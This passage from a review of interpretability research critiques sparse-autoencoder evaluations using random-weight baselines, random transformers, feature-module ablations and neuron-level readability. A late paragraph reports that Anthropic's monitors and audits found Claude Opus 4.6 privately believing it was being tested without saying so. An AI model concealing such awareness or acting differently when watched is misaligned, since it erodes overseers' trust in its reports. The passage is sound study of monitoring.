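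In the frozen-decoder version, the directions stayed random while the encoder learned when to use them. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could change the thresholds and the directions but not what each score measured about a state. In the soft-frozen version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could turn by at most about 37 degrees. The researchers chose this limit after noticing that directions in an ordinary autoencoder had barely moved by the time most of the improvement in reconstruction had occurred.

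The researchers used several tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, one language model described a feature based on the passages where it was most active, and another used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in each of 100 further passages. In the probing test, a simple classifier had to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from only one or five features. In the editing test, the researchers learned which features to copy from one subject to another. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still report that people in Paris speak French.

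These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. Some of the soft-frozen version's features had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness".

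Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match trained autoencoders, and therefore that passing these tests does not show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The conclusion about the tests is convincing, but "match" is too strong. No single random version equalled the trained autoencoder throughout. Among the random versions, the frozen decoder did best on probing and the soft-frozen decoder did best on editing. The trained autoencoder scored significantly higher in 41 of 60 comparisons, which covered single-feature probing and editing across two models and three layers. The other 19 are weak evidence of equality, because each comparison had only three training runs per version.

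The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, so training can put a good deal of information into it. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.3. With the tighter limit, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the one-feature probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

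The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for interpretability, because the test is about when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Only about 30% of the features in the frozen-encoder version scored above 0.7. Trained activation patterns therefore seem considerably easier to describe than random ones, though a researcher who shows only the best examples could make either version look interpretable.

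The editing test has weaknesses too. Its score is the average of how often the chosen attribute changes and how often other attributes stay the same. An edit that did nothing would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second, an average of 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so their agreement says little about their features. The test also uses training to choose which features to copy, and a trained edit can work in places that have no special connection to the property, as Wang and Veitch found with attention heads.

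One could reply that features matter as groups, so testing them one at a time is unfair. Korznikov and colleagues point out that even with five features, the best random version came within 3–8% of the trained one. But the table partly supports the reply, because the trained version's lead over the best random version grew from 0.03 with one feature to 0.05 with five. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three random versions.

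### Autoencoders on random transformers

The same question arises when the autoencoder is trained normally but the language model is random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 2026) tested this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, the researchers replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight table. In a second, they randomized everything except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. In a third, they used Pythia's weights from before training.

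They also made a control in which each occurrence of a token entered the trained model as a new list of random numbers, so the same word had a different input each time. They then trained autoencoders on each version, with 32 active features per token, and scored 100 features per layer by how well a language model could use a description of a feature to tell where in a text it was active.

The random models scored much like the trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models than for the largest.

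A random model can't have learned what legal terminology is, but it still carries information about its input. A given word tends to produce similar states wherever it occurs, and most words are rare. If the input is a sum x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most of the activities in z are zero, multiplying by any weight table W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change but z doesn't, so the output has the same sparse description as the input. In simulations, random networks with a ReLU even seemed to make their inputs sparser. It is unclear from the study how much of the result comes from the text and how much from the network.

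An autoencoder that finds a feature for the word "Paris" in a random model has therefore found something real, but the model didn't learn it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this result to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "active" regions because it didn't correct for the number of tests. The two cases differ slightly, because the salmon's activity was noise, whereas a random transformer's activity depends on the text. The remedy the paper proposes suits both cases. Researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives, including the possibility that an untrained network would support it equally well.

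Some measures do separate trained from random models. The random-transformer study used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there become more abstract. In random models it stayed lower, because features tended to respond to one or a few tokens.

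The study also cites two earlier results that favour trained models. Interpretability scores distinguished trained from random transformers when they had only one layer, and autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be rare in the way words are, which would leave a random model with less sparse structure to pass on from its input. The researchers accept that autoencoders can capture something learned, but argue that high average scores don't demonstrate it.

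### Features that change behaviour

Interventions provide evidence of a feature's effects, which descriptions of its activity can't. In the experiment on names in GPT-2, for example, removing a single direction had a specific effect. These effects depend on more than the feature's activity. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer behaviour.

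Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested groups of features instead. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with questions that combined a subject and a relation, such as China and "capital city". Existing autoencoders supplied 16,384 features for each layer. For every token, the researchers kept the five most active features in each layer, then linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9. After discarding features active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a candidate module.

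The correlation threshold is less strict than it looks, because two features that are both active only on the word "China" in a prompt have a correlation of 1 whatever they represent. The case for modules therefore depends on the ablations.

Usually only two or three of the candidate groups for a question had a large effect on the answer. With all groups intact, the model gave "Beijing" a 97% probability as the capital of China. When Deng and colleagues ablated the China group, the most likely answers became other capitals, led by Madrid at 39%. When they ablated the group for capital cities instead, "Beijing" fell to 6% and the model became more likely to name a country.

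They also ablated one group while amplifying another. Replacing China with Nigeria in this way should make the model answer "Abuja" to a question about China's capital. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the amplified groups:

| Questions | Subject replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
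| Changes to verbs, such as past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, using only the most influential feature from each group lowered the three success rates to 83%, 83% and 75%. This supports the reply that features can work collectively, although single features were quite effective alone.

The country groups also come close to the definition of a functional module. Ablating them left accuracy at 100% on country questions with other subjects and relations, at 100% on verbs and at 93% on translations. The verb groups do not come close, since ablating them lowered accuracy to 63% on other verb questions and to 73% on countries.

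These results are much stronger evidence than a list of plausible feature names. The names were often wrong. For example, none of the groups from questions about Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain. However, Deng and colleagues chose the final groups by hand, partly by checking which ablations changed the answers in a sensible way. They tested replacement with differently worded prompts but the same small sets of countries and words, so replacement might work less well on new subjects. As with brain stimulation, successfully amplifying a group doesn't show what it normally does.

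Given the random-autoencoder results, researchers could repeat the procedure with a frozen decoder to see whether it also produces a "China module" with specific effects. If it did, the original effects would still be real, but they would be poor evidence that the trained autoencoder had divided the model's activity in a way that matches the model's functional organization.

### Features that are active most of the time

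Deng and colleagues discarded features active on more than 1% of tokens, but the model seems to need them. In preliminary experiments, ablating these features made the output incoherent in both grammar and meaning. A search confined to sparse features can find feature groups for China and capital cities but miss what the model uses to write a sentence about either. The frequently active features may resemble the keystone neurons in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, which every task depended on.

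Deng and colleagues mention the incoherence only briefly and give no figures. Frequently active features may carry more total activity, so ablating them may cause a larger disturbance. A fair comparison would remove an equal amount of activity from sparse features.

Training an autoencoder to be sparse also affects which frequent features it learns. A feature with an activity of 1 on every token adds λ to the average loss, while one with the same activity on one token in 1,000 adds λ/1,000. A frequent feature therefore has to reduce the average reconstruction error much more than a rare one to lower the total loss. If the model uses a direction on every token, the autoencoder may split it among several rarer features, in which case the researcher sees several sparse features where the model has one dense direction.

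### Are single neurons readable after all?

Recent work also questions whether language models need this kind of translation. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why single neurons seemed to have several unrelated jobs in InceptionV1, an image model that supplied much of the early evidence. When Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, roughly 90% of the neurons had one main job when Cammarata counted positive and negative activity separately. That percentage depends on which weak responses count and what counts as one job, two choices that also mattered in the dispute over grandmother cells.

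Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responded to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. These topics have little in common, but the neuron made the model more likely to answer "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap identified what neurons add with the Jacobian lens, which the October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes as a way to find the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

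This doesn't rule out superposition, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. But it weakens the assumption that researchers must learn a new list of directions before studying a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

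### Which tools the laboratories use

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to break a whole model down into readable parts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described this change at Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that Anthropic's team had also shifted from this long-term aim towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team now investigates why models misbehave and tries to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Work on sparse autoencoders continues, however, and the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* includes a new version that works with averages over whole turns of a conversation.

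According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving easier. Tools that do this now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool in May, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns a recorded state into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this.

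This method requires descriptions to be text, just as a sparse autoencoder requires them to be sparse. The fluency of an explanation, like the shortness of a list of active features, is therefore a result of the design rather than a discovery. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction but didn't directly reward true explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, including changes to the prompts.
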